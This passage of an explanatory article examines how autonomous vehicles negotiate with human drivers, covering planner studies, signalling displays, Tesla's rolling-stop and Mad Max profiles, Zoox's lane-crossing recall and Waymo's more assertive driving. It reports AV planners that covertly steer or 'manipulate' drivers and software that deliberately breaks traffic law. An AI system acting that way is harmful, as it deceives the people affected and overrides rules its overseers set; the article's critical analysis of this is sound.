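An AV that is always prepared to brake as hard as the car in front could follow at 9.7 metres, leaving very little room for a cut-in. But it would have to brake at 8 metres per second squared whenever the gap became too short, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous if someone is close behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, which would also determine how easily people can push in front of AVs.

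### Drivers who don't react as predicted

A planner that expects another driver to brake is dangerous if that driver doesn't. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) reproduced the driver model from Sadigh's planner and tested it on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 5,581 cases in which a driver moved one lane to the left and tried to learn a separate reward function for each. The learning method failed in 2,302 cases. In the other 3,279, they simulated a driver with the learned reward in the same situation.

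The simulated drivers changed lanes, as the human drivers had, in 40.2% of cases. They stayed in their lane in 18.1%, drove off the road in 15.0% and hit another vehicle in 26.7%. The test was meant to be easy, since each simulated driver faced the situation it had been trained on and was given the exact future paths of all the other cars.

Some of the crashes may be due to how Siebinga's team set up the test. The simulated driver planned only a fifth of a second ahead, or about 6 metres at the average motorway speed in the recordings, and a person who looked no further ahead would crash too. The team also didn't test a complete AV, which might have coped with bad predictions by replanning. But the results show that a model can influence ten people in a simulator and still describe human driving poorly.

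The researchers left out lane changes to the right because the model couldn't explain them. German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward function has no term for following rules. It also has no term for taking turns, so the simulated driver might let a car in to avoid a collision, but never because it was that car's turn.

### Bluffing

Sadigh's planner assumes that the AV acts and the human responds. A driver can reverse these roles by showing that they won't respond. In the earlier example, the AV inferred that a driver who didn't slow down was probably distracted. An attentive driver who knows this can hold their speed, or stare straight ahead, until the AV yields. Estimates of selfishness have the same weakness, because a driver can make the AV wait by acting selfishly for a few seconds. Sadigh acknowledges that her model of the human "would certainly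 not work well in adversarial scenarios".

Better detection can only partly fix this. Even if the AV suspects a bluff, it can't safely ignore the chance that the driver really is distracted, and RSS would require it to brake either way. The AV has to make bluffing less rewarding in some other way.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving car that punished people for driving out of turn. Americans on Mechanical Turk played an online game in which they and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents in each, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. For 18 participants, the self-driving car always backed off the bridge if they drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, it also backed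 off, but it honked and then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round, so that they could earn no more than 2 cents. If they behaved, it went back to cooperating.

About 15% of participants in each group never took the car's turn. Among those who did, all 16 who faced the submissive car took its turn again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the punishing one. Most of those 17 stopped after a few more rounds. One participant who faced the submissive car called it "completely submissive" and said they had just done whatever helped them win. The horn may have contributed to the effect, since people hadn't understood what the car was doing without it.

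Doing the same on a real street would be hard. The robotaxi may never meet that driver again, and if it blocks whoever comes next, it punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Holding up traffic for 18 seconds would also annoy everyone else in the queue. A more practical response is to resist within the same encounter. For example, the AV could edge back towards the gap after the driver has refused to yield, while keeping enough room to stop.

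### Being steered

Even if these planners work perfectly, people may object to what they do. In Sadigh's study, the AV slowed drivers down and made them change lanes because its reward function favoured these outcomes, not because it needed the space. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes that AVs use the same ability to arrange traffic more efficiently, and acknowledges that this kind of optimisation can "manipulate" human drivers. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated AV that tests how fast the driver behind wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second (83 km/h), the AV brakes to block the driver next to a wide gap in the neighbouring lane, so that the driver moves into it.

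Human drivers influence each other all the time, and nobody would call it manipulation when a driver edges into a lane they have to join. The other driver can see that they want to merge and decide whether to let them in. A driver stuck behind a braking AV doesn't know that the braking is meant to move them elsewhere, and may just think the AV drives badly. They may also be worse off, even if traffic as a whole flows better.

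An AV that is good at predicting people could also exploit them. In Cooper's bridge game, a self-driving car that moves first and expects the human to respond sensibly does best by crossing first every time, even without the right of way. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planners are making AVs more aggressive, and proposes adding a term for courtesy towards the other driver to the AV's reward function. Adding this term also made the model fit recordings of human drivers better, so people already seem to consider the trouble they cause each other.

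## Showing intent through movement and light signals

The planners in the previous section predict what a human driver will do, but the driver also has to predict what the AV will do. People do this mostly by watching how a car moves. In *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, Schuler, Quante and colleagues filmed drivers negotiating a stretch of road too narrow for two cars and found that they communicated mostly through implicit signals, which are cues in the movement itself, such as speed and position. An AV can make the same movements and can also carry a display that shows what it is about to do.

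### Fifty drivers and three kinds of AV

Yang and colleagues compared an AV that responds to the other driver with two AVs that follow a fixed policy. Fifty New Yorkers, aged 27 on average, wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through junctions that had yield signs on both roads and no traffic lights.

Each participant drove 12 trials in random order and met each AV once in each of four scenarios. In three of these, the cars approached at right angles. Either both went straight, both turned left, or the car on the right turned left while the other went straight. In the fourth, the cars came from opposite directions and both turned left. The team chose these from 27 layouts because they caused the most conflicts in pilot tests. In the right-angle scenarios, one group of participants met an AV coming from the right, which gave it right of way, while the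 other group had right of way themselves.

The AVs looked identical, and each began by matching the participant's speed so that both cars would arrive together. After that, they behaved differently:

- The always-yielding AV slowed down, held a low, steady speed to the edge of the junction and then drove through.
- The never-yielding AV drove straight through.
- The responsive AV used a neural network trained on earlier recordings of pairs of human drivers. If the network judged that crossing was appropriate, the AV went. If not, it kept slowing and consulted the network again until conditions improved.

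After each trial, participants rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales. The researchers analysed the 544 of 600 trials in which participants said they had noticed the other car.

| Rating | Responsive AV compared with always-yielding | Responsive AV compared with never-yielding | Effect of AV type (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 points lower | No significant difference | 0.025 |
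| Relaxation | 0.55 points higher | 0.90 points higher | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.49 points lower | 0.78 points lower | 0.151 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of AV accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors. By a common convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. The type of AV therefore had a large effect on how relaxed or stressed people felt, but a small one on how much they hesitated.

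Participants hesitated no more with the never-yielding AV than with the responsive one. One said they had little to think about when the car firmly decided to go. Drivers could tell from its clear signal what to do, but they found this AV the most stressful of the three, and 20 participants called it aggressive and 15 reckless.

The always-yielding AV was a poor example of yielding because it never clearly stopped. One participant couldn't tell whether it would wait or pass slowly through the junction. Another called it "pushy aggressive" and compared it to people who inch forward to hurry others along. The extra hesitation is therefore evidence against unclear yielding, and a car that stopped well back from the junction might have done much better. A participant who had encountered Waymo's cars in San Francisco recalled that both vehicles would stop for up to 30 seconds, and that the participant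 usually went first.

Participants also rated the responsive AV as the most like real traffic, at 8.3 out of 10, against 7.4 for the never-yielding AV and 7.3 for the always-yielding one. Yang's team expects the same software to do less well in places with other driving habits. Even in New York, participants' ideas about priority differed from the law. Asked what decides who yields, 46 of the 50 mentioned the order of arrival and 36 mentioned where the other car was turning, but only four mentioned yielding to the right. Most believed that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever side it comes from. An AV that took priority over them because it was on the right could therefore seem rude.

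Yang's team did not test whether drivers learn to exploit the responsive AV. Each participant met it only four times, in a different scenario each time, and among other AVs that looked the same. Participants also received a flat $15, so going first earned them no extra money. The simulator recorded how people drove, but the published analysis covers only their ratings and comments. Participants may have felt relaxed partly because the responsive AV let them through more often, but the analysis doesn't report who went first.

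Drivers could exploit contingent behaviour in a way that such short encounters would not reveal. If the recorded drivers usually stopped for someone who kept going, the network has probably learned to do the same. A driver who discovers this can keep going every time, and the AV will always yield. To test this, researchers could let people meet a recognisable AV dozens of times, pay them for the time they save, and compare how often they push in front of it with how often they push in front of a human driver.

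### Reading a car's movements

Yang's participants disagreed about what a slow, steady approach meant, so some movements are evidently easier to read than others. Michael Rettenmaier, Sabrina Dinkel and Klaus Bengler compared nine of them in *Communication via motion* (2021). In a simulator, 34 drivers met an oncoming AV where double-parked vehicles on both sides left room for only one car. German law gives neither driver priority if they arrive together. The AV held its speed, braked in one step or braked in two, while either keeping its line or moving sideways by one of two distances. It moved towards the edge of the road to yield and towards the centre to go first. When it moved sideways, drivers got through faster, crashed less and rated its communication significantly higher.

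The sideways shift works well because a driver sees an oncoming car almost head-on, which makes its speed hard to judge. Suppose the two cars are 50 metres apart and each is doing 30 km/h. The AV, which is 1.8 metres wide, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and moves 1 metre sideways over its next 10 metres, which takes about 1.5 seconds. By then, the braking has made the AV look only 0.3 degrees narrower than if it had kept its speed, but the shift has moved it about 2 degrees to the side. The driver is therefore much more likely to notice the shift than the braking.

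Holding a normal speed usually shows that a car will not yield, while early braking shows that it will. Braking also makes a car's nose dip slightly, a movement called pitch. *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?* (Li, Lee and colleagues) cites evidence that pitch also helps people recognise yielding. An AV that brakes very gently for its passengers' comfort will pitch less, so other drivers may miss this cue.

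Even a clear movement doesn't help if it comes too late. Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021), in *The Matter of How and When*, estimated that a driver needs 1.34 seconds to notice a signal, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal. At 30 km/h, the driver travels 11 metres in that time and another 17 while braking gently. The AV therefore has to signal when the driver is at least 28 metres from where they would need to stop. When the researchers used this timing in a simulator, drivers braked before the signal in 122 of 248 encounters. Much of that braking was unnecessary, so the researchers recommended signalling earlier.

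### Adding a display

The same experiment tested whether a display on the AV's front would help. The display showed the edges of the road and an animated arrow, which was green when the AV was yielding and orange when it was going first. Each of the 31 drivers encountered every combination of display, sideways shift and intention three times.

When the autonomous vehicle yielded, drivers took longest to get through if it only slowed down. They were quicker when it also shifted sideways, quicker still when it used the display instead of shifting, and quickest when it did both. The display's arrow appears immediately, while the shift takes more than a second to build up. But drivers' decision times did not differ statistically significantly between the display and the shift, and adding the shift to the display did not significantly speed up their decisions.

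The shift seems to have mattered more for safety. Few of these encounters ended in a crash, and none did when the AV moved sideways, with or without the display. After signalling, the simulated AV did not react to the driver, so a real one might have avoided the crashes.

Earlier simulator studies in Munich also favoured displays. *Passing through the bottleneck* (Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues, 2019) found that 46 drivers got through a narrow road faster when the AV used a front display or a laser projection than when it showed nothing. In *After you?!* (2020), Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler assigned 43 drivers to meet AVs either with or without a display. The display group passed faster and had fewer crashes.

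A display may add less when the movement is clear. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 40 drivers with British licences rated cars approaching them on a narrow road. The researchers told them that some cars were automated and that an experimenter was driving the others from a second simulator, but the same software controlled them all. These labels did not affect how safe, understandable or trustworthy the cars seemed. Yielding cars scored higher on all three when they moved a metre aside. A cyan light band that meant "yielding" made an AV seem safer and more trustworthy, but made it easier to understand only when it did not move aside.

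In *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues, 2023), 24 people drove their own cars on a test track, where they met a small Volkswagen whose driver was hidden inside a car-seat costume. An LED panel on the Volkswagen's grille showed white bars spreading outwards when the car was about to go, or bars merging in the middle when it was slowing. The researchers explained both signals beforehand.

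| Signal on the panel | Trials in which the participant went first |
|---|---|
| Slowing | 64 of 72 |
| None | 32 of 72 |
| Going | 19 of 72 |

Participants' decisions can't be attributed to the panel alone, because the hidden driver also drove defensively when the panel signalled slowing and assertively when it signalled going. Participants mentioned the panel in about half of their reasons for waiting for a car that signalled going, and in half of their reasons for passing one that signalled slowing. They also mentioned the car's speed, distance and position. The track tests ran at around 10 to 12 km/h, so participants had much longer to study the panel than they would on a fast road.

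### When the message changes

Drivers expect an AV that signals it will yield to do so, and Rettenmaier's team examined what happens when it doesn't. In the final encounter of the experiment with 31 drivers, an obstruction blocked only the AV's side, so German law required the AV to yield. At 50 metres from the obstruction, the AV displayed the green arrow, moved to the edge and began to slow. At 30 metres, it stopped detecting the oncoming car. It switched to the orange arrow, moved back towards the centre of its lane and drove on.

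All 31 drivers reported noticing the failure, but 48% crashed. In similar tests, the crash rate was 95% in the earlier study that used a display and 97% in the one that used movement. Changing both signals may have given drivers a better warning, although different people took part in each study. Rettenmaier and Bengler concluded that drivers in theory had enough time to avoid a crash, but that an AV should never change its manoeuvre after signalling.

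A real AV sometimes has to change its plan, for instance when a child runs into the road. Switching from yielding to going is mainly where the danger lies, because the other driver may already have accelerated. Switching from going to yielding usually delays everyone a little, provided the AV can still stop comfortably and nobody is too close behind.

The effects can also outlast the encounter. In *After you?!*, drivers who had experienced the broken promise took longer to pass AVs afterwards and found the display less useful. In *Communication via motion*, the failure significantly reduced drivers' trust.

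A display can also be wrong about what the car is doing. When it conflicts with the car's movement, the other driver should rely on the movement, because a car that has already slowed needs less room to stop. But in five of the test-track trials, participants thought the Volkswagen was going too fast for its slowing signal, yet relied on the panel and went ahead.

An AV also needs a safe way to withdraw an offer to yield that nobody accepts. In the experiment by Li's team, a yielding car set off again if the participant hadn't gone within five seconds. On a real street, a stopped AV could change its signal, wait longer than the 1.3 seconds or so a driver needs to respond, and then begin to move. In the encounter described earlier, the car gave the family at the kerb no such warning before it started moving after 11 seconds.

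### What robotaxis display

In 2018, the industry had no standard for signalling intent, according to Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018). Ford used a blinking panel above the windscreen, while Drive.ai, a start-up testing robotaxis in Dallas, put English text on the sides of its vans.

Waymo's Jaguars have LED panels around their roof domes that can show a customer's initials to help them find the right car. Waymo has also introduced moving grey and white rectangles to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding, and a yellow walking figure to tell drivers behind that someone is crossing. Electrek (2023) reports that Waymo added rooftop icons to warn people nearby when a passenger is about to open a door. None of these signals indicates to an oncoming driver who should go first, so drivers still depend on the car's movement and ordinary lights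 for that.

American regulators are proposing a standard light, but it would show only that a car is driving itself. On October 23, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced a draft rule on cyan marker lamps, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, explains that manufacturers could fit four to eight of them around the front, sides and rear. The lamps would be optional, and would stay lit without flashing whenever the software was driving and nobody was expected to watch the road. The agency is inviting comments on the draft for 30 days after its official publication.

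Mercedes-Benz tested similar turquoise lights in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025, and China is studying the idea. These lights would make AVs easier to recognise, with the advantages and drawbacks discussed earlier. However, a driver at a crossroads would see the same light whether the AV was about to stop or go.

The draft would also conflict with some signals that researchers have tested. In the experiment by Li's team, cyan meant the AV was yielding. Under the American proposal, an AV going straight through a junction would display cyan too. The draft doesn't let manufacturers add more cyan lights along the body, so they would need another colour for a yielding signal.

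### Signals read by the wrong person

Colours can also mislead because people may disagree about what they describe. Eleven of the 24 drivers on the test track wanted a coloured display, particularly one with red and green. Some participants wanted the colours to show the AV's intention, while others wanted them to work like traffic lights and show people what to do. Green could therefore mean either "I am going" or "you can go", and flashed headlights confuse drivers in the same way.

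A signal meant for one person is often visible to several. *eHMI for All* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which an AV has a light band on its front, sides and rear that blinks when the AV has stopped. In one scenario, the AV and two other cars meet at an unmarked junction where traffic law leaves each waiting for another. A light on every side can show both drivers that the AV has stopped, but not which of them it is waiting for. If both take the light as an invitation to go, they may drive into each other.

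Some message may still be better than none in such a deadlock. In *Investigating the Effects of External Communication*, 17 people in virtual reality found displays helpful at a deadlocked junction and got through faster. But the study also included AVs that received radio warnings of an approaching emergency vehicle and blocked the junction in advance. The researchers found that this unfamiliar behaviour caused confusion and six accidents. A driver who doesn't know why an AV is blocking the road may not realise that its signals are a warning.

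Movements can also reach the wrong person. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021) found that an AV showed it was yielding more effectively by moving towards a pedestrian than by moving away. But the Munich experiments found that an AV should move to the edge of the road when giving way to an oncoming driver, so a pedestrian on that side may think it is stopping for them. They are safe while it waits, but may be halfway across when the other car has passed and the AV sets off. Before setting off, the AV has to check for people who might have misread its signal, as well as for the driver it was signalling to.

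### Clear signals and drivers who push

An easily understood AV may also be easier to exploit. Some participants on the test track deliberately went first when the Volkswagen signalled that it was going. In 8 of the 23 reasons they gave, they said they were testing what the car would do, and they were pleased when it waited for safety reasons. Twice, the hidden driver had already entered the narrow stretch and had to reverse out because a participant insisted on going. These participants' questionnaires suggested that they generally drove considerately, so curiosity alone can lead people to ignore a signal.

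As in the yielding game, a "going" signal works only while drivers believe it. Once they learn that the AV always backs down, the signal will stop deterring them, even if they understand it clearly.

A clear yielding signal has less downside once the AV has decided to give way, because it only helps the other driver go sooner. Timing the signal is harder. Rettenmaier and Bengler recommend signalling early, which avoids unnecessary braking but also means giving up the turn early. An AV without priority can reasonably slow down and move aside as soon as it sees a conflict, but one with priority does better to resist early, as described in the first section, and to signal yielding only when it has decided to let the other driver through.

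The AV can show clearly what it is doing now without revealing exactly when it will give way. At 50 km/h, once the brakes take effect, it needs 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², and 19 metres at 5 m/s². If it always starts braking at 32 metres when someone pushes in, drivers can learn to hold out until that point. They can't be sure when it will give way if it sometimes waits until 25 metres, which requires braking at about 3.9 m/s².

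The AV could still stop every time, but its passenger would sometimes feel harder braking and a car behind would have less warning. It should also end this uncertainty as soon as the other driver seems distracted rather than determined. Of the 24 drivers on the test track, 11 wanted the AV to be defensive when priority was unclear, while 13 wanted it to respond to what the human was doing. One participant argued that AVs should insist on their rights so that people would be less likely to take advantage of them.

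## Tesla's rolling stops and norms that break the law

Creeping forward at a junction and taking turns at a merge are usually legal, but some equally common driving habits are not. Carmakers have to decide whether their software may deliberately break the law by copying them. Tesla's driver-assistance software copied the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without fully stopping.

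### Seven conditions

On October 20, 2020, Tesla sent customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta a software update that let their cars roll through some all-way stops. The cars were not autonomous vehicles, because a human at the wheel had to supervise the software and was legally responsible for what the car did.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if all of these conditions held:

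1. The FSD Beta profile settings had the feature switched on.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough on the approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop. The fourth condition mentions only moving cars, but a driver who has stopped at the line and has the next turn isn't moving. Tesla's report doesn't define "relevant", so it is unclear whether a car could have rolled through in front of that driver.

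A later version offered three driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. InsideEVs reported that Average and Assertive both allowed rolling stops. The profiles also controlled following distance and lane changes, so a driver choosing a general style was also choosing whether the car could roll through stop signs.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, met Tesla about the feature on January 10 and 19, 2022. On January 20, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and switch the feature off with another software update. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

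In its acknowledgement of the recall, the regulator, NHTSA, wrote that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla gave much the same reason in its report, but did not estimate the increase or mention traffic law. American recalls deal with safety defects and breaches of federal vehicle standards, and a traffic offence is not automatically either.

### How dangerous is a rolling stop?

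Rolling stops are common among human drivers. The Nissan researchers saw many drivers who never fully stopped. John Trinkaus, an American business professor, repeatedly watched drivers at stop signs in a New York suburb between 1979 and the mid-1990s. Over that period, the share who stopped fully fell from roughly a third to almost none. His observations were informal and local, so they don't give a national rate.

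The risk is harder to measure. *Analysis of motor-vehicle crashes at stop signs in four US cities* (Retting, Weinstein and Solomon, 2003) found that stop-sign violations accounted for about 70% of the crashes studied. To estimate how dangerous it is to roll slowly through an empty junction, we would also need to know how often drivers do this without crashing.

At 5.6 mph, or 2.5 metres per second, a car can stop in about 2 metres if its software reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it can avoid most things it detects. The main danger is a cyclist or car that the software has missed. A full stop gives the software and the supervising driver more time to notice them.

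Human supervision doesn't always catch such mistakes. In July 2025, more than three years after Tesla agreed to remove its rolling-stop feature, a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign in New Jersey and hit another car, killing that car's 82-year-old driver. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirmed its driver-assistance system was engaged. Police were still investigating when Lambert wrote the article.

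Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths caused by the feature in the 15 months before the recall. But its report doesn't give the number of rolling stops, so it's unclear how reassuring this is. If cars make n rolling stops without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a million rolling stops without a crash, for example, the rate could be as high as about 3 per million.

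Suppose, using invented rates, that each of the 53,822 cars rolled through two junctions a day, or about 39 million a year in total. At 3 crashes per million rolling stops, that would cause about 118 crashes a year. The time saved would be small. A car that brakes to a halt from 2.5 metres per second and speeds up again, both at 2 metres per second squared, loses 1.25 seconds, plus however long it stands still. Because the same small risk applies to every car running the software, a carmaker needs much stronger evidence of safety than one driver's accident-free record.

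### From Assertive to Mad Max

Tesla issued another recall in February 2023, covering all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reports that the problems included failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits.

In October 2025, Tesla added a cautious driving profile called Sloth and brought back a fast one called Mad Max. Tesla said in the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, that more assertive profiles had higher maximum speeds. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) describes videos, posted within a day, of cars in Mad Max mode going more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs. The videos don't show how often this happened.

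Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual describes five driving profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard adjusts to the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both even more. The selection varies by country. The Driven tested an Australian version in June 2026 that offered every profile except Mad Max.

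NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD just before the Mad Max release. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) concern cars that drove through red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. These look like mistakes rather than habits copied from human drivers, since few careful drivers would defend either manoeuvre.

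Because the human driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law, NHTSA is focusing on whether the driver has enough time to intervene when the software does something unexpected. By this test, a sudden turn into an oncoming lane is worse than steady speeding, because the driver can see the speed on the speedometer and correct it, though speeding can still be unsafe.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for crash timelines, total miles driven with FSD and an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. The agency had 62 complaints by then, up from 44 in October, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla had until January 19, 2026 to answer, but obtained several extensions. The last, in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), gave it until April 17 to finish its account of the crashes. NHTSA does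 not seem to have published a finding yet.

The agency also contacted Tesla about Mad Max and repeated that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). In the summer of 2026, police stopped a Tesla driver in Parker, Colorado, for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He insisted that FSD had been driving, but the police told him that he was still responsible.

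His complaint had some basis, even if his legal argument was wrong. Drivers could previously choose how far above the limit the car could go, but the newer software replaced that setting with the profiles. 凤凰网's *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜* (2026) reports that owners asked Tesla to restore a speed cap and that Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, refused, calling user-set limits an "anti-pattern". Drivers can still change profile or brake, but they can't tell the car to match traffic only up to the legal limit.

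European officials have objected to the speeding itself. The Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 and supported its use across the European Union. But Sweden's Transport Administration asked the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed a setting that let drivers choose how far above the speed limit the car could go, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). Electrek commented that North Americans generally accept some speeding, while visitors to Sweden are warned to obey the limit.

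Belgium approved Tesla Full Self-Driving in June. In September, a Belgian road-safety group reported that the system had exceeded the speed limit in most of the 30 km/h zones where the group tested it around Brussels, and had tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

Blaming the supervising driver won't work for AVs. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 of these vehicles. The petitioner supplied three videos and alleged no crashes. The agency must decide whether the evidence justifies an investigation.

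### Zoox and the lane line

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, took a stricter view of a common human habit, crossing lane lines at junctions. On August 26, 2025, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped there briefly, facing oncoming traffic. Zoox then searched its driving data and by December 5 had found 62 cases of its vehicles crossing a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction.

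None of the manoeuvres led to a collision. Zoox updated its software in November and December and recalled 332 vehicles, including some test vehicles with human drivers. It told Reuters that the manoeuvres, "while common for human drivers, didn't meet our standards".

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) gives several causes for the line crossings. The software had mislabelled double-parked vehicles, changed route unexpectedly and made poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. In the last case, two sensible rules can conflict, because a vehicle stuck in a junction should clear it for other drivers but may have to cross a line to do so. Zoox called the crossings unnecessary, which implies that others may be necessary, such as going round a broken-down lorry when the other lane is clear.

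### May an AV break the law?

Under strict compliance, an AV never deliberately breaks a traffic law. The public can then see which rules it follows, and companies don't decide for themselves which laws matter. But an AV that can't cross a line to pass a broken-down lorry may block the road for hours.

A more flexible policy would allow exceptions where rules conflict or safety requires them, so the AV could pass the lorry or swerve over a line to avoid a child. The difficulty is deciding who defines the exceptions and how a regulator can check that the software doesn't use them for convenience.

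A third policy is to match what careful drivers do, including their minor traffic violations. This may make the AV easier for other drivers to predict. But someone has to choose which drivers count as careful, and traffic recordings show how people commonly drive, which may not be carefully.

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a "competent and careful driver". The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar idea to AVs by requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

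This doesn't give an AV permission to copy a careful driver's offences, because the 2024 Act also requires an authorised vehicle to be able to drive itself legally, which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. "Acceptably low" leaves some room for mistakes and awkward cases, but a company that programmed its cars to speed every day would have trouble arguing that the risk was low.

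### One stop sign on an empty street

Suppose an AV approaches an all-way stop on a residential street, with clear views and nobody around. Strict compliance requires it to stop. So does the policy with exceptions, because no rules conflict and stopping is safe. The policy of matching careful people is the only one that might let it roll through, if we count the many otherwise sensible drivers who do so as careful. Under the British standard, it should stop, because a driver who disregards a stop sign is not doing what the law expects.

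The best argument for letting AVs roll through stop signs is that the rule was made for human drivers, who have to look left and right in turn, while an AV's sensors can watch every direction at once. An AV moving at walking pace may already have done everything the stop is meant to achieve. But it could also wrongly conclude that the street is empty because its sensors or software missed a cyclist, and a full stop is most useful in that case.

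Rolling through an empty junction also doesn't help the AV negotiate, because no other drivers are there to expect it. If lawmakers think a full stop is pointless, they can change the rule, as Idaho did for cyclists, who have been allowed to treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982. Until lawmakers change the rule for AVs, saving a second or two seems a poor reason to break the law.

### A road where everyone speeds

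Suppose an AV joins a busy highway where the limit is 55 mph and everybody else is doing 65. If it keeps to the limit and there are 20 cars per kilometre in the next lane, one will overtake it about every 11 seconds. Drivers behind it will have to slow down or change lanes, and each lane change risks a crash.

In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer on Google's self-driving project, told Reuters that the project's cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph because driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic could be dangerous. If driving more slowly is dangerous on a particular road, the policy with exceptions would allow the AV to speed there. But the exception would apply for as long as the traffic kept speeding, which might be most of the day.

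The difference in speed is only 4.5 metres per second, so a driver who notices the AV from 60 metres back has about 13 seconds to respond. Driving at 55 may therefore be safe enough in a slow lane with good visibility. A brief exception is easier to justify on a short slip road, where the AV may have to match the traffic's speed to merge.

Matching the speed of traffic also carries risk. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so it is 40% longer at 65 mph than at 55. If two cars traveling at those speeds begin braking equally hard at the same place, the faster one will still be going about 35 mph where the slower one stops. Driving 10 miles at 65 mph instead of 55 saves less than two minutes.

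The British standard doesn't clearly favour either speed on safety grounds alone. A careful driver might worry about both the longer braking distance and the cars coming up behind. But the speed limit still applies, and it is no defence that everyone else is breaking it. For an AV, keeping to 55 in the slow lane seems the better default, with exceptions for specific dangers that its developers can describe and a regulator can check.

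The argument for matching traffic is weaker on slower streets. If a car doing 40 km/h and one doing 30 km/h brake equally hard from the same place, the faster car will still be travelling at 26 km/h where the slower one stops. In a school zone, a child may be standing there, and an impatient driver behind the AV can usually slow down.

If many AVs match the speed of traffic, they also help set it. Tesla's software already chooses a speed based on the posted limit, the speeds of surrounding vehicles and past data from other Teslas. If every car on a road copied the others, none would bring the speed back down. AVs that kept to the limit could slow everyone behind them on a single-lane road, which would annoy many drivers but might weaken the habit of speeding.

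Keeping to the speed limit doesn't let other drivers exploit an AV the way always yielding at a junction does, because drivers who overtake it don't take its turn. The AV can also hold its turn at a junction without speeding or ignoring a stop sign.

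## Waymo's change to more assertive driving

Waymo's robotaxis used to give up their turn so readily that people in a hurry dreaded getting stuck behind one. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that when a Waymo and another car reached a stop sign at the same time, the Waymo would wait for the other driver to go. It would also let in drivers trying to get round a car turning left. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the robotaxis had become much pushier.

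Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Bindley doesn't say when this began, but the earliest dated incidents in the article are from September 2025. Waymo updates its software regularly, so the driving style may have changed in several steps.

### Why Waymo wanted assertive cars

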